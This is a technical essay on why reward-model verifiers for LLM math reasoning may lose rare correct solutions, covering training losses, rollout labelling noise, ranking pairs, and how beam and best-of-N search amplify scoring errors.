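# Why verifiers trained to separate right from wrong may fail when correct solutions are rare

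## Generators, verifiers and the problem of rare correct solutions

Large language models solve mathematical problems by writing out a solution step by step, ending with an answer. They sample the text randomly, so the same model produces different solutions to the same problem, and on a hard problem most may be wrong and a few right. A common approach is to sample many attempts from one model, the generator, and have a second model, the verifier, choose among them. Each complete attempt, from the problem to a final answer, is a reasoning trace. The verifier has to score traces without access to the correct answer, because in real use nobody knows it yet.

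Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) described an early version of this arrangement in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 traces for each of several thousand grade-school word problems, labelled every trace right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier to predict the label. For each new problem, they sampled 100 traces and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A verifier much smaller than the generator still worked well, which led them to suspect that it was often "relying on relatively coarse heuristics".

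Coarse heuristics may be enough when many of the traces are correct. Hong, Yu and Pan (2026) argue in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* that verifiers fail when almost none are, and that the usual way of training them causes this failure.

### One correct trace in sixteen

Here is a counting problem invented for illustration. Five people sit at a round table, and two of them, Ana and Ben, refuse to sit next to each other. If seatings that differ only by a rotation count as the same, how many seatings are there? The answer is 12.

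Suppose a generator writes 16 traces. Eleven get 72 by counting seatings as if the chairs were in a row. Four contain other errors. The remaining trace is correct. It puts Ana in any chair, since rotation makes all chairs alike. Two of the four remaining chairs are then open to Ben, and the other three people can be seated in 6 ways, which gives 2 × 6 = 12.

One of the 16 traces is correct, so the problem counts towards coverage, which is the share of problems with at least one correct sampled trace (also written pass@k for k samples). The user receives the correct answer, 12, only if the selection method picks that trace. Random selection picks it one time in 16, and a perfect verifier picks it every time. Majority voting, which needs no verifier, returns the most common answer, 72.

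In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. As they increased the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Their best method for selecting an answer, which used majority voting and a reward model, improved only from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems correct.

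Rare correct answers usually seem to come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses, which no verifier could have found. Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 traces with correct answers, taken from the easier grade-school problems, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. In the small sample of 15 traces from problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem whose reference answer was wrong.

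Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, expresses the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance of selecting it if it exists. The same paper shows why even a decent generator rarely succeeds on many problems. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem on 27% of its tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries per problem would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. An average success rate can therefore hide many problems on which success is sparse, meaning that the success rate p (the chance that one more attempt is correct) is so low that few or none of the sampled traces are correct.

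One correct trace in 16 attempts also gives a rather imprecise estimate of p. A generator with p = 1/16 produces at least one correct trace in 16 attempts only 64% of the time, and a generator with p = 1/100 still does so 15% of the time. Problems that look alike in a sample of this size may differ several-fold in difficulty.

### What verifiers score

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on outcomes, labeling a trace good if its final answer was right. These labels are easy to obtain but sometimes misleading, because a trace can reach the right number through flawed reasoning. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step, or each prefix, which is a partial trace cut off after some step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback and found that outcome labels were an efficient way to get correct final answers,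 but that getting correct reasoning required process feedback or something close to it.

According to *LeanPRM* (2026), most step labels come from human annotators or from sampled continuations. To label a step using continuations, researchers cut the trace after that step, let the generator finish it several times, and use the correctness of the results as the label.

These two sources of labels measure different things. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) distinguishes verifiers that predict whether a step is correct from verifiers that estimate the probability of reaching a correct final answer from the current prefix. The opening step "put Ana in any chair" is valid, so it should get a high step-correctness score, but its estimated probability of final success should be low if the generator usually makes a mistake later.

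The opening of a solution is a viable prefix if it can still lead to a correct final answer. Viability is hard to test. Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each prefix 16 times on MATH problems and counted the prefix as valid if any completion succeeded. A prefix with a 1% success rate would fail that test 85% of the time, so most viable prefixes with success rates this low would be labeled invalid.

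Verifiers also differ in how they produce a score. A discriminative verifier, trained by regression, classification or pairwise ranking, reads the trace and outputs a number directly. A generative verifier writes out its checking in words before giving a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this matters. In a word problem about streaming services, two subscriptions cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The candidate solution overlooks "each" and charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier, averaging over several written checks, scored it 0.0015.

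That is a false acceptance, a high score for a wrong candidate. Hong and colleagues focus mainly on the opposite error, false rejection, where a correct trace or a viable prefix gets a low score. When a system returns only the top-scoring trace, either error can make it return a wrong answer. For example, if a correct trace scores 0.7 and a wrong one scores 0.999, the system returns the wrong one, whichever score was at fault.

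### Best-of-N and beam search

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N, which samples N complete traces, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It discards no traces before that final comparison. In the running example N is 16, so the verifier has to score the trace ending in 12 above the other fifteen.

Beam search applies the scores earlier. In Yu and colleagues' version, the generator proposes K candidate steps, the verifier ranks the resulting prefixes, and the search keeps the b highest-ranked. The generator then proposes K/b continuations for each kept prefix, and the cycle repeats until the traces are complete. With K = 16 and b = 4, the search discards twelve of the sixteen first steps. If the verifier ranks "put Ana in any chair" fifth, the search discards it and never returns to it.

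Beam search saves computation by dropping paths that look bad. This often helps, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports consistent improvements over best-of-N on problems of medium difficulty. But at every step, beam search needs a verifier that can recognise a good prefix before the answer is visible.

### The claim of Hong, Yu and Pan

Hong and colleagues tested the unmodified open model Qwen-2.5-7B on 500 MATH problems. A single trace was correct 57.7% of the time. A perfect verifier choosing among 16 traces per problem would have reached 88.6%, so a verifier could raise accuracy by at most about 31 percentage points.

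They blame missing those points partly on what they call discriminative objectives. Pointwise regression fits a number to each step or trace. Pairwise ranking trains the verifier to score the better of two candidates higher. They say both "inherently penalize exploration paths" that don't bring high confidence early on or don't offer a valid pair to compare. They propose training the verifier to estimate flow, the total reward of all finished traces below a prefix. Flow is a sum, whereas the usual score is an average.

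Much of their paper argues that reinforcement learning makes a generator's rare correct traces even rarer. Whether or not it is right, that argument doesn't settle anything about verifiers, and it uses "rare" in a different sense. There, rare traces are the two least likely correct traces for each problem, so even an easy problem with dozens of correct traces has two of them. In the verifier experiments, correct solutions are rare when at most 2 of 16 samples for a problem are correct. The claim about verifiers requires correct solutions to be rare in this latter sense, as they are in the running example.

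Hong and colleagues call such problems a "needle in a haystack", an image Hinton and Nowlan (1987) had already used for evolutionary search in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. In tree search, *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) uses the phrase in an exact sense, for a full binary tree with a single target node. Systematic enumeration beats sampling on that tree, but sampling wins by an exponential margin if half the nodes at the target's depth are solutions. The paper's search algorithms recognise the target when they reach it, whereas a verifier can have the correct trace among its candidates and still rank it below a wrong one.

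The argument of Hong and colleagues contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

*Verifiers do worse when successes are rare.* Some of this is plain arithmetic. Imagine a verifier that accepts 90% of correct traces and 10% of wrong ones, on easy and hard problems alike, and a system that returns a random accepted trace. Iyengar derives the success rate of this rule. If τ is the share of correct traces that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then as the number of samples grows, success on a problem approaches

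$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

At p = 1/2 the limit is 90%. At p = 1/16 it is 37.5%, because in a batch of sixteen with one correct trace, the verifier accepts an average of 0.9 correct traces and 1.5 wrong ones. At p = 1/100 it is about 8%. The verifier's error rates are the same in all three cases, and it has no bias against unusual reasoning. Yu and colleagues find that selection failures block a search more often where valid prefixes are sparse. This is evidence of trouble, but a verifier with constant error rates would show the same pattern. The claim becomes more interesting if the error rates get worse on hard problems, so that the verifier is less likely to accept a lone correct trace there than a correct trace on an easy problem.

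Even if error rates do get worse when correct solutions are rare, the discriminative objective may not be the cause. Hard problems supply few correct traces to learn from under any training objective. They may also be harder to check, and the verifier may be too small for them. A fair test would change only the loss and keep the data, the model and the use of the scores the same. Comparisons between discriminative and generative verifiers do not quite do this. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that its generative verifier beats discriminative ones trained on about a hundred times as many step labels. But that verifier also writes a long chain of reasoning for each check, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so the gain could come from the extra computation as easily as from the different loss.

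*A flow objective repairs the fault.* This claim could be true even if the discriminative loss did not cause the fault, since a flow-trained verifier may differ from other verifiers in other ways, such as the size of the rewards or the rule for combining step scores into a score for the whole trace. The claim could also be false even if the diagnosis is correct, because the verifier has to learn the flow below a prefix from samples. On a problem like the seating puzzle, those samples contain one correct trace and fifteen wrong ones, whichever loss the researchers choose.

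## What regression and ranking losses teach when successes are rare

Take a single prefix with success rate p, to which the verifier gives a score v. Each continuation has an outcome y, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training adjusts the verifier to make a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the outcomes, as small as possible on average. Pointwise training mostly uses one of two losses, squared error or cross-entropy:

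$$L_{\text{SE}} = (v-y)^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\,y\ln v + (1-y)\ln(1-v)\,\big]$$

Over many continuations of the same prefix, y equals 1 in a fraction p of them, so the average squared error is

$$(v-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the score, and the first is zero at v = p. For cross-entropy, the slope of the average loss is (v − p)/(v(1 − v)), which is zero only at v = p. Both losses therefore have their minimum at the true success rate, whether a prefix succeeds once in a thousand tries or half the time.

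Pairwise ranking usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores. If candidate a is correct and candidate b is wrong, and the verifier gives them scores r_a and r_b, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\ln \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a and b are two prefixes with success rates p_a and p_b. The generator continues each of them once, and the pair enters training only if one continuation succeeds and the other fails. With unlimited pairs, the loss is smallest when

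$$r_a - r_b = \ln\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} - \ln\frac{p_b}{1-p_b}$$

The scores are then the log-odds of success plus an arbitrary constant, and they too put the prefixes in the right order.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, all three losses rank a prefix with a 2% chance of success above one with a 1% chance, so it is not literally true that these objectives inherently penalise unpromising paths. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about squared error, which converges to the true value with large samples and a well-specified model. The paper attributes errors in practice to models that cannot represent the true values, imperfect optimisation and finite samples. If rare successes cause special trouble, it must come from one of these sources.

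### Labels from a handful of rollouts

Researchers estimate p by sampling continuations, called rollouts. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), Math-Shepherd, MiPS and OmegaPRM introduced this method in 2024. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches it, and 0 otherwise.

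With m rollouts, a viable prefix shows no success at all with probability (1 − p)^m, and both kinds of label are then zero.

| Success rate p | No success in 8 rollouts | No success in 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | practically never |
| 10% | 43% | practically never |
| 5% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 28% |

Researchers commonly use eight rollouts per step. To cut the chance of a false zero to 5%, they would need 59 if each rollout has a 5% chance of success and 299 if each has a 1% chance.

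Hard labels show differences between low success rates more clearly than soft labels do. A hard label records whether any of m rollouts from a prefix succeeds, so a verifier trained on hard labels with cross-entropy converges to 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that a single rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, this is 8% when p is 1%, 34% when p is 5% and 99.6% when p is 50%. Prefixes stay in the right order, but the differences between low success rates grow and those between high ones almost disappear. Soft labels, which record the fraction of rollouts that succeed, keep the original scale. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, show that a soft label is an unbiased estimate of p with variance p(1 − p)/m, and that no other unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a lower variance. When p is 5%, the standard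 deviation with eight rollouts is 7.7 percentage points, which is larger than p itself. They reduce the variance by mixing in rollouts from the next step, which helps about as much as going from eight rollouts to ten.

Rollout labels can be wrong about whether a step is correct, however, because a generator may recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made this their main criticism in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, after training verifiers for Alibaba's Qwen models on about 500,000 problems with eight rollouts per step. When these verifiers chose among eight traces, they did no better on average than majority voting. On ProcessBench, which asks a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or declare it free of errors, they did much worse than a verifier trained on a smaller set of human labels.

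One comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the labels. They labelled the steps in the same 860,000 problems and solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a large language model as judge. On grade-school problems, the verifier trained on rollout labels accepted 91% of correct solutions, and the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 99%. On olympiad problems, the figures were 41% and 97%. The discriminative verifier trained on rollout labels therefore rejected most correct solutions to hard problems, and changing the labels almost eliminated this fault. But rollout labels do not always have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the public Math-Shepherd data, which also has rollout labels, it accepted 94% of correct olympiad solutions but located the error in only 7% of faulty ones.

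A false zero can also do harm beyond the step it labels. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after one labelled incorrect, so a false zero on "put Ana in any chair" would leave the rest of a correct solution out of the training data. OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first error with fewer rollouts. A false zero at the midpoint would send that search into the earlier half of the solution, where every step is sound.

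To remedy this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. Hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones after this filtering, though the two had differed little before it. Performance fell as the team raised the threshold for a positive label from one success in eight rollouts to seven. This fits the arithmetic above, since a higher threshold turns more viable prefixes into negatives.

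Later work has traced the noise to hard problems more directly. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) took 3,400 solutions with human step labels and had four open models label the same steps with eight rollouts each. Labels that marked a sound step as the first error were concentrated on problems that the labelling model rarely solved. To correct for this, *SCAN* adjusts the labels of steps shortly before the first apparent error. It divides each step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, such a step with a 5% success rate gets a label of 1. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a ratio, counting a step as good if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. It uses up to 128 rollouts on problems that the model solves less than 10% of the time.

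In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that hard rollout labels agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model that produced the rollouts. They first use a language model to discard successes that depended on correcting the step being labelled. Then they train a verifier, replace any label that differs sharply from its prediction with that prediction, and repeat. Their average score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 57.4, but almost all of the improvement on hard problems came from catching more errors; the share of correct olympiad solutions that the verifier accepted rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%. The relabelling step looks risky when successes are rare, because it can overwrite a lone positive label if the verifier's prediction is much lower.

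Several of these methods also exclude the hardest problems. Zhao and colleagues sample up to 2,048 traces per problem and discard the problem if none or all of them are correct. Ding and colleagues label steps only on problems where the model's success rate exceeds a threshold. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the verifier gets little or no training on the problems where Hong and colleagues say verifiers fail.

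### The cost of a tenfold error

Even with perfect labels, a model of limited size cannot fit every prefix exactly, and the loss determines which errors are worth fixing. Suppose a verifier scores a prefix with a 10% chance of success as 1%. This adds (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 to the unavoidable squared error. Scoring a 60% prefix as 50% adds 0.01. An update that fixes the second error but introduces the first therefore lowers the total squared error, even though it makes the score for a hard problem ten times too low.

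| Error | Squared error | Cross-entropy (nats) | Squared difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% scored as 50% | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 10% scored as 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 | 5.3 |
| 1% scored as 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 | 5.3 |

Under cross-entropy, the tenfold error at a 10% success rate adds seven times as much to the loss as the small error at 60%, so the same update would raise the loss. The tenfold error's contribution still shrinks in proportion to the success rate p, and at 1% it is again smaller than that of the small error. Under squared error, it shrinks with the square of p. Easy problems therefore dominate training under both losses, but much more so under squared error.

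Hong and colleagues trained their pointwise baseline with squared error, but process reward models more often use cross-entropy, according to Xie and colleagues. A failure of the baseline on very hard problems could partly reflect that choice, which may limit how far the results generalise. On ordinary problems the choice seems to make little difference, since Sun and colleagues found that regression and two ways of modelling a distribution of values gave comparable results.

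Cross-entropy has its own problem with false zeros. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft rollout labels as cross-entropy targets and treats labels near 0 or 1 as high-confidence estimates that give strong training signals. A viable prefix whose rollouts all happened to fail would get a label of 0, so training would lower its score as strongly as if it were a dead end.

The last column of the table measures error on a log scale, so only the ratio between the verifier's estimate and the true value matters. A tenfold underestimate gives an error of 5.3, the square of ln 10, at any success rate. This ratio also matters in theory, since Rohatgi and colleagues state their results on guided generation in terms of it. Hong and colleagues' flow loss is also a squared difference of logarithms.

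However, the figure of 5.3 assumes that the training target is the logarithm of the true success rate. A log-scale loss on individual outcomes works differently. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so wrong answers need a small positive reward. With the rewards that Hong and colleagues chose, 10 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, the best log-score for a prefix is the average logarithm of its rewards, (2p − 1) ln 10, which is linear in p. Giving a 10% prefix the score appropriate to a 1% prefix now adds 0.17 to the loss. This is about 21 times the earlier 0.0081, and the penalty for every other error grows by the same factor. The log scale changes the incentives only if the outcomes are averaged or added before taking the logarithm.

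### Pairs that never form

The Bradley-Terry loss does not have this weakness. At its minimum, a prefix with a 10% chance of leading to a correct solution scores ln 11, or about 2.4, higher than one with a 1% chance, which is a large difference. But the loss needs pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, and these are hard to get when successes are rare. If each continuation of a prefix is correct with probability p, two continuations differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 1/2, 12% at p = 1/16 and 2% at p = 1%.

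Hong and colleagues built their training data by sampling 16 traces per problem and adding one extra continuation at about half of the intermediate steps. If solutions have ten steps, that makes roughly 80 forks per problem. With a success rate of 50% at every fork, about 40 of them would have one correct and one wrong branch. With a success rate of 1%, between one and two would, on average.

Comparing whole traces gives more pairs but not much more information. In the running example, one correct trace and 15 wrong ones yield 15 pairs, all containing the same correct trace. Anything peculiar to that trace, such as its length or opening phrase, distinguishes it from the wrong ones just as well as its reasoning does. At p = 1%, the large majority of problems have no correct trace among the 16 and so yield no pairs.

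Ranking may be the better objective when there are enough pairs. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on the same matched pairs in a simulation, one with cross-entropy and one with the Bradley-Terry loss. The Bradley-Terry network ordered steps with nearly equal scores more accurately. But even from PRM800K, a large public dataset of human judgments on solution steps, they got only about 26,000 pairs with a shared prefix.

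They increased the number to about 220,000 by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step. In the seating puzzle, "2 × 6 = 12" straight after "put Ana in any chair" would be a negative example, although the equation is true. This teaches the verifier to check whether a step follows from what comes before it. But the verifier might also learn to reject correct solutions that skip a step, and an unusual correct solution could well skip one.

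### Imbalanced data

Hong and colleagues suggest that discriminative training on imbalanced data causes verifiers to treat valid but rare reasoning as noise. That explanation requires wrong examples to outnumber correct ones, but in most collections of step labels, correct steps outnumber wrong ones. According to Agrawal and colleagues, 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of the complete traces are, because one wrong step makes the trace wrong. *Athena* (2025) reports that 81% of steps are positive in a set of 300,000 examples with rollout labels.

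Agrawal and colleagues blame this surplus of correct steps for the opposite fault, false acceptance. They also argue that false acceptances are worse, since in best-of-N they cap accuracy, while false rejections only mean more samples are needed. But their proof lets N grow without limit. With N = 16 and p = 1/16, a verifier that rejects half of all correct traces reduces the chance that at least one correct trace is accepted from 64% to 40%, and there are no further samples to make up for it.

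In any case, imbalance by itself does not put prefixes in the wrong order. If correct examples get w times the weight of wrong ones, the minimum of the cross-entropy moves from p to wp/(wp + 1 − p). This still increases with p, so reweighting changes the scores but not the ranking. Any benefit from balancing must come from better learning on limited data, and the evidence for that is mixed:

- *StepWiser* (2025) discards examples of the majority class until the two classes are equal, and describes this as essential for stable training. Its verifier writes out its reasoning and learns by reinforcement learning.
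- *Athena* repeats solutions that contain errors. Doing so twice raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.2% in a best-of-8 test, and repeating them ten times gave 74.9%.
- *DC-W2S* (2026), which deals with reasoning in biology, balances its data by how reliable the labels appear to be instead of by class.

The closest test of training with few positive examples comes from a different field. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trained small classifiers on language models' internal states for tasks such as spam detection. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives beat training on a balanced set by about 0.05 in AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. With 50 or more positives, the advantage almost vanished. If this carries over to verifiers, it would be a mistake to discard wrong traces to match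 the number of correct ones when correct ones are scarce.

### Recognising the problem instead of the step

A verifier trained on thousands of problems can reduce a pointwise loss considerably by recognising which problems are hard. Suppose half of the training problems are easy, and every prefix on them has a success rate of 90%. On the other half, which are hard, half of the prefixes are good and succeed 10% of the time, and the rest are bad and never succeed. A verifier that gives every prefix 0.9 on easy problems and 0.05 on hard ones does not separate good prefixes from bad ones on the hard problems. Yet compared with giving every prefix the same score, it achieves 99% of the possible reduction in squared error and 96% of the possible reduction in cross-entropy.

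Pairs from the same problem do not allow this shortcut, because the problem's difficulty adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. The argument against discriminative objectives leaves out this advantage of ranking losses by grouping them with regression.

Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that pooled training gives poor local rankings. In this setting, a value network, or critic, estimates the expected reward at each point in a solution. *VinePPO* (2024) compared such a network with reference values from 256 rollouts per step and found that the network was close to chance at picking the best next step for most of training. *TPPO* (2026) finds that critics do not reliably learn whether a step makes success more or less likely, even with continued training. In one example of a change they missed, the false claim that an equation has x = 0 as its only solution lowered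 the chance of success by 99 percentage points. In another, a correct counting step raised it by 43 points.

These results fit the pooling explanation but do not establish it. Unlike a verifier for a frozen generator, a critic has to follow a generator that changes during training. *VinePPO* instead attributes part of the problem to poor generalisation, because the network can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, but not for later steps, which are more varied. A sharper test would compare how well a verifier orders prefixes within each problem with its accuracy across problems, separately for easy and hard problems.

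A limited verifier can also penalise unusual reasoning in another way. Suppose it can only tell whether a solution looks conventional, and 60% of conventional-looking solutions in the training data are correct, against 20% of unconventional ones. The best possible scores are then 0.6 for conventional-looking solutions and 0.2 for unconventional ones. A correct but unconventional solution to the seating puzzle scores lower than a wrong but conventional one, and more data of the same kind would not help. This is probably the most plausible version of Hong and colleagues' complaint. But the problem lies in what the verifier can distinguish, so a different loss would help only if it led the verifier to learn better distinctions.

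Hard problems may also be harder to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that as problems got harder, verifiers rejected more correct answers, with no consistent change in how well they spotted wrong ones. The paper links these false rejections to the verifiers' own answers, which were more often wrong on harder problems. Such errors can occur without a regression or ranking loss.

### What labelled traces can guarantee

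Learning theory puts a price on rare cases. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, consider a verifier that learns from random traces with perfect labels, including the position of the first faulty step. If the learner chooses from a finite set H of possible verifiers, and one of them is always right, then

$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

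labelled traces are enough to find a verifier with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the same arithmetic as the rollout labels. A verifier with an error rate of ε or more goes through m traces without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and m has to be large enough to rule out all such verifiers in H. For a set of 2^100 verifiers, an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives about 7,200 traces.

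A verifier with a 1% error rate may still be useless for rare successes. If a tenth of all traces come from hard problems and one in sixteen of those is correct, correct traces on hard problems make up 0.6% of the total. A verifier could reject every one of them and stay within the 1% limit. Ruling this out requires a smaller error limit ε, and the number of labelled traces needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. If only 1% of the traces on hard problems are correct, they make up 0.1% of the total, and the verifier needs more than 72,000 labelled traces. So rare successes are learnable in principle, but the number of labelled traces needed rises in proportion to their rarity. Noisy labels, which the formula doesn't account for, increase that number further.

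Balcan and colleagues also have a much more pessimistic result for a learner that gets only one random correct trace per problem and no wrong ones. If it must never accept a faulty trace, it may need a number of examples proportional to |H| rather than log |H|, which is infeasible for the set of 2^100 verifiers. This result is easy to misapply to sparse success, which is nearly the reverse situation because wrong traces are abundant. When each problem has only a few correct traces and the learner gets all of them, Balcan and colleagues recover the logarithmic bound, because any departure from those traces can serve as a negative example.

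The formula above applies only to new traces from the same source as the training data. Balcan and colleagues point out that a generator no longer produces such traces when it responds to a rejection by changing a step and trying again. The verifier's feedback can therefore move the generator outside the range in which the verifier is reliable.

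## How search turns small scoring errors into lost solutions

Search picks the candidates with the highest scores, which favours those the verifier happens to overrate. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) explains the effect with an auction. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the one who overestimates most wins, which economists call the winner's curse. Among ten bidders, one with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

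The same thing happens to prefixes. Suppose each score is a prefix's true quality plus normally distributed noise, and call the standard deviation of the noise one unit. A search compares 16 first steps for the seating puzzle, and only "put Ana in any chair" is viable. Without noise, it would score two units above the others. With noise, it beats any single rival 92% of the time, but it has to beat all 15. The highest of their 15 noise terms averages about 1.7 units, which offsets most of the lead, so the viable prefix comes first only 59% of the time. A wider search can make this worse. Against 255 wrong prefixes, the highest noise term averages about 2.8 units, and the viable prefix comes first only 22% of the time.

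This growth is slow. According to a standard bound in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the expected maximum of N such noise terms is at most √(2 ln N). Here, 17 times as many rivals add only 1.1 units.

A wider search usually also finds more viable prefixes. If one in 16 of 256 candidates is viable, the search has 16 viable prefixes and 240 wrong ones, and a viable one scores highest 93% of the time. If each candidate instead has a 1 in 256 chance of being viable, going from 16 candidates to 256 raises the chance of sampling at least one viable prefix from 6% to 63%, but raises the chance of choosing one only from 4% to 19%. The wider search is still better, though it discards most of the viable prefixes it finds. When the scoring noise is normal and equally large for all candidates, sampling more of them at a single step never lowers the chance of choosing a viable one, because a higher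 top score is stronger evidence of viability.

Rare success also makes the scores less informative. Arbuzov defines the reliability of a score as the share of its variance that comes from true quality. With a two-unit gap and one unit of noise, reliability is 50% when half the candidates are viable, 19% when one in 16 is, and 4% when one in 100 is. As reliability falls, luck accounts for more of the top score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that, without systematic bias, the highest-scoring of K candidates overstates its true gain by an average of (1 − h²)σκ, where h² is the reliability, σ is the standard deviation of the measurements and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws.

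### A lower bound on the damage

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) turn this argument into theorems about step-by-step search. They assume that a prefix's score is its true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and that neither σ nor the bound on the bias grows with depth.

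Their first theorem concerns greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring prefix at each step. Suppose the candidates include N\* viable prefixes and N⁻ non-viable ones. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before noise. Then for every number λ,

$$\Pr(\text{greedy search keeps a non-viable prefix}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^*}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right]$$

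where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The proof uses a threshold λ above the best noise-free score of any viable prefix. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix gets more than λ of upward noise, so none exceeds the threshold. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable prefix exceeds it, even if noise has to make up the full gap Γ. If both happen, the top-scoring prefix is non-viable. The bound holds for any λ, so one can choose the value that makes it strongest.

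Each additional viable prefix makes the first factor smaller, and each additional non-viable one makes the second larger. A weak generator therefore makes both factors larger, because it supplies few viable prefixes and many non-viable ones. The table applies the theorem to the examples above, with a lead of two noise units.

| Candidates | Failure guaranteed by the theorem | Actual chance of failure |
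|---|---|---|
| 1 viable, 15 wrong | 20% | 41% |
| 1 viable, 255 wrong | 58% | 78% |
| 16 viable, 240 wrong | 2% | 7% |

The second theorem also accounts for the luck of the generator. If each of N continuations is viable with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is at least

$$(1-p)^N+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}\,a^k\left[1-b^{\,N-k}\right]$$

Here a = Φ(λ/σ) and b = Φ((Γ + λ)/σ), with Γ now an upper limit on the lead for all candidate sets. The first term is the chance that the generator produces no viable continuation. The sum covers the cases in which it produces k viable continuations but the verifier prefers a wrong continuation. With p = 1/16, N = 16 and the same two-unit lead, the first term is 36% and the whole bound is 44%, while the actual chance of failure is 55%.

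A lead of two noise units is optimistic for hard problems. If the verifier estimates success rates, a prefix with a 5% chance of success should score only 0.05 above a dead end, so its lead reaches two units only if the noise is 0.025 or less. With noise of 0.05, the lead is one unit, and the viable prefix outscores all 15 rivals only 26% of the time. A bias of one noise unit against unusual reasoning would also reduce a two-unit lead to one if the viable prefix reasons in an unusual way.

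The training objective can matter because it may change the lead, the bias or the noise. But the theorems apply to any scores that satisfy the assumptions, whether the verifier learned by regression, ranking, writing out its checks or estimating flow. Even a verifier with no bias against rare reasoning loses rare solutions in this way, so such losses are not evidence that discriminative training is the cause.

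### Many steps, many chances to fail

Greedy search can succeed only if it keeps a viable prefix at every step. If it loses a viable prefix with probability at least δ at each step, then after T steps it still has one with probability at most (1 − δ)^T. With a 5% loss per step, only 36% of searches still have a viable prefix after 20 steps. To raise that to 90%, the loss per step would have to be about 0.5%.

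Joo and Klabjan's corollary on depth is slightly more general, because the risk can vary with the step and with the search so far. The chance of surviving the whole search is then at most the product of the stepwise survival bounds, averaged over search histories. The losses do not have to be independent, since each risk assumes that the search has survived up to that point. Joo and Klabjan write in their abstract that non-viable prefixes become more likely to get spuriously high scores as depth increases, but they assume that the noise stays the same or shrinks with depth. The number of chances to make a fatal choice does necessarily grow.

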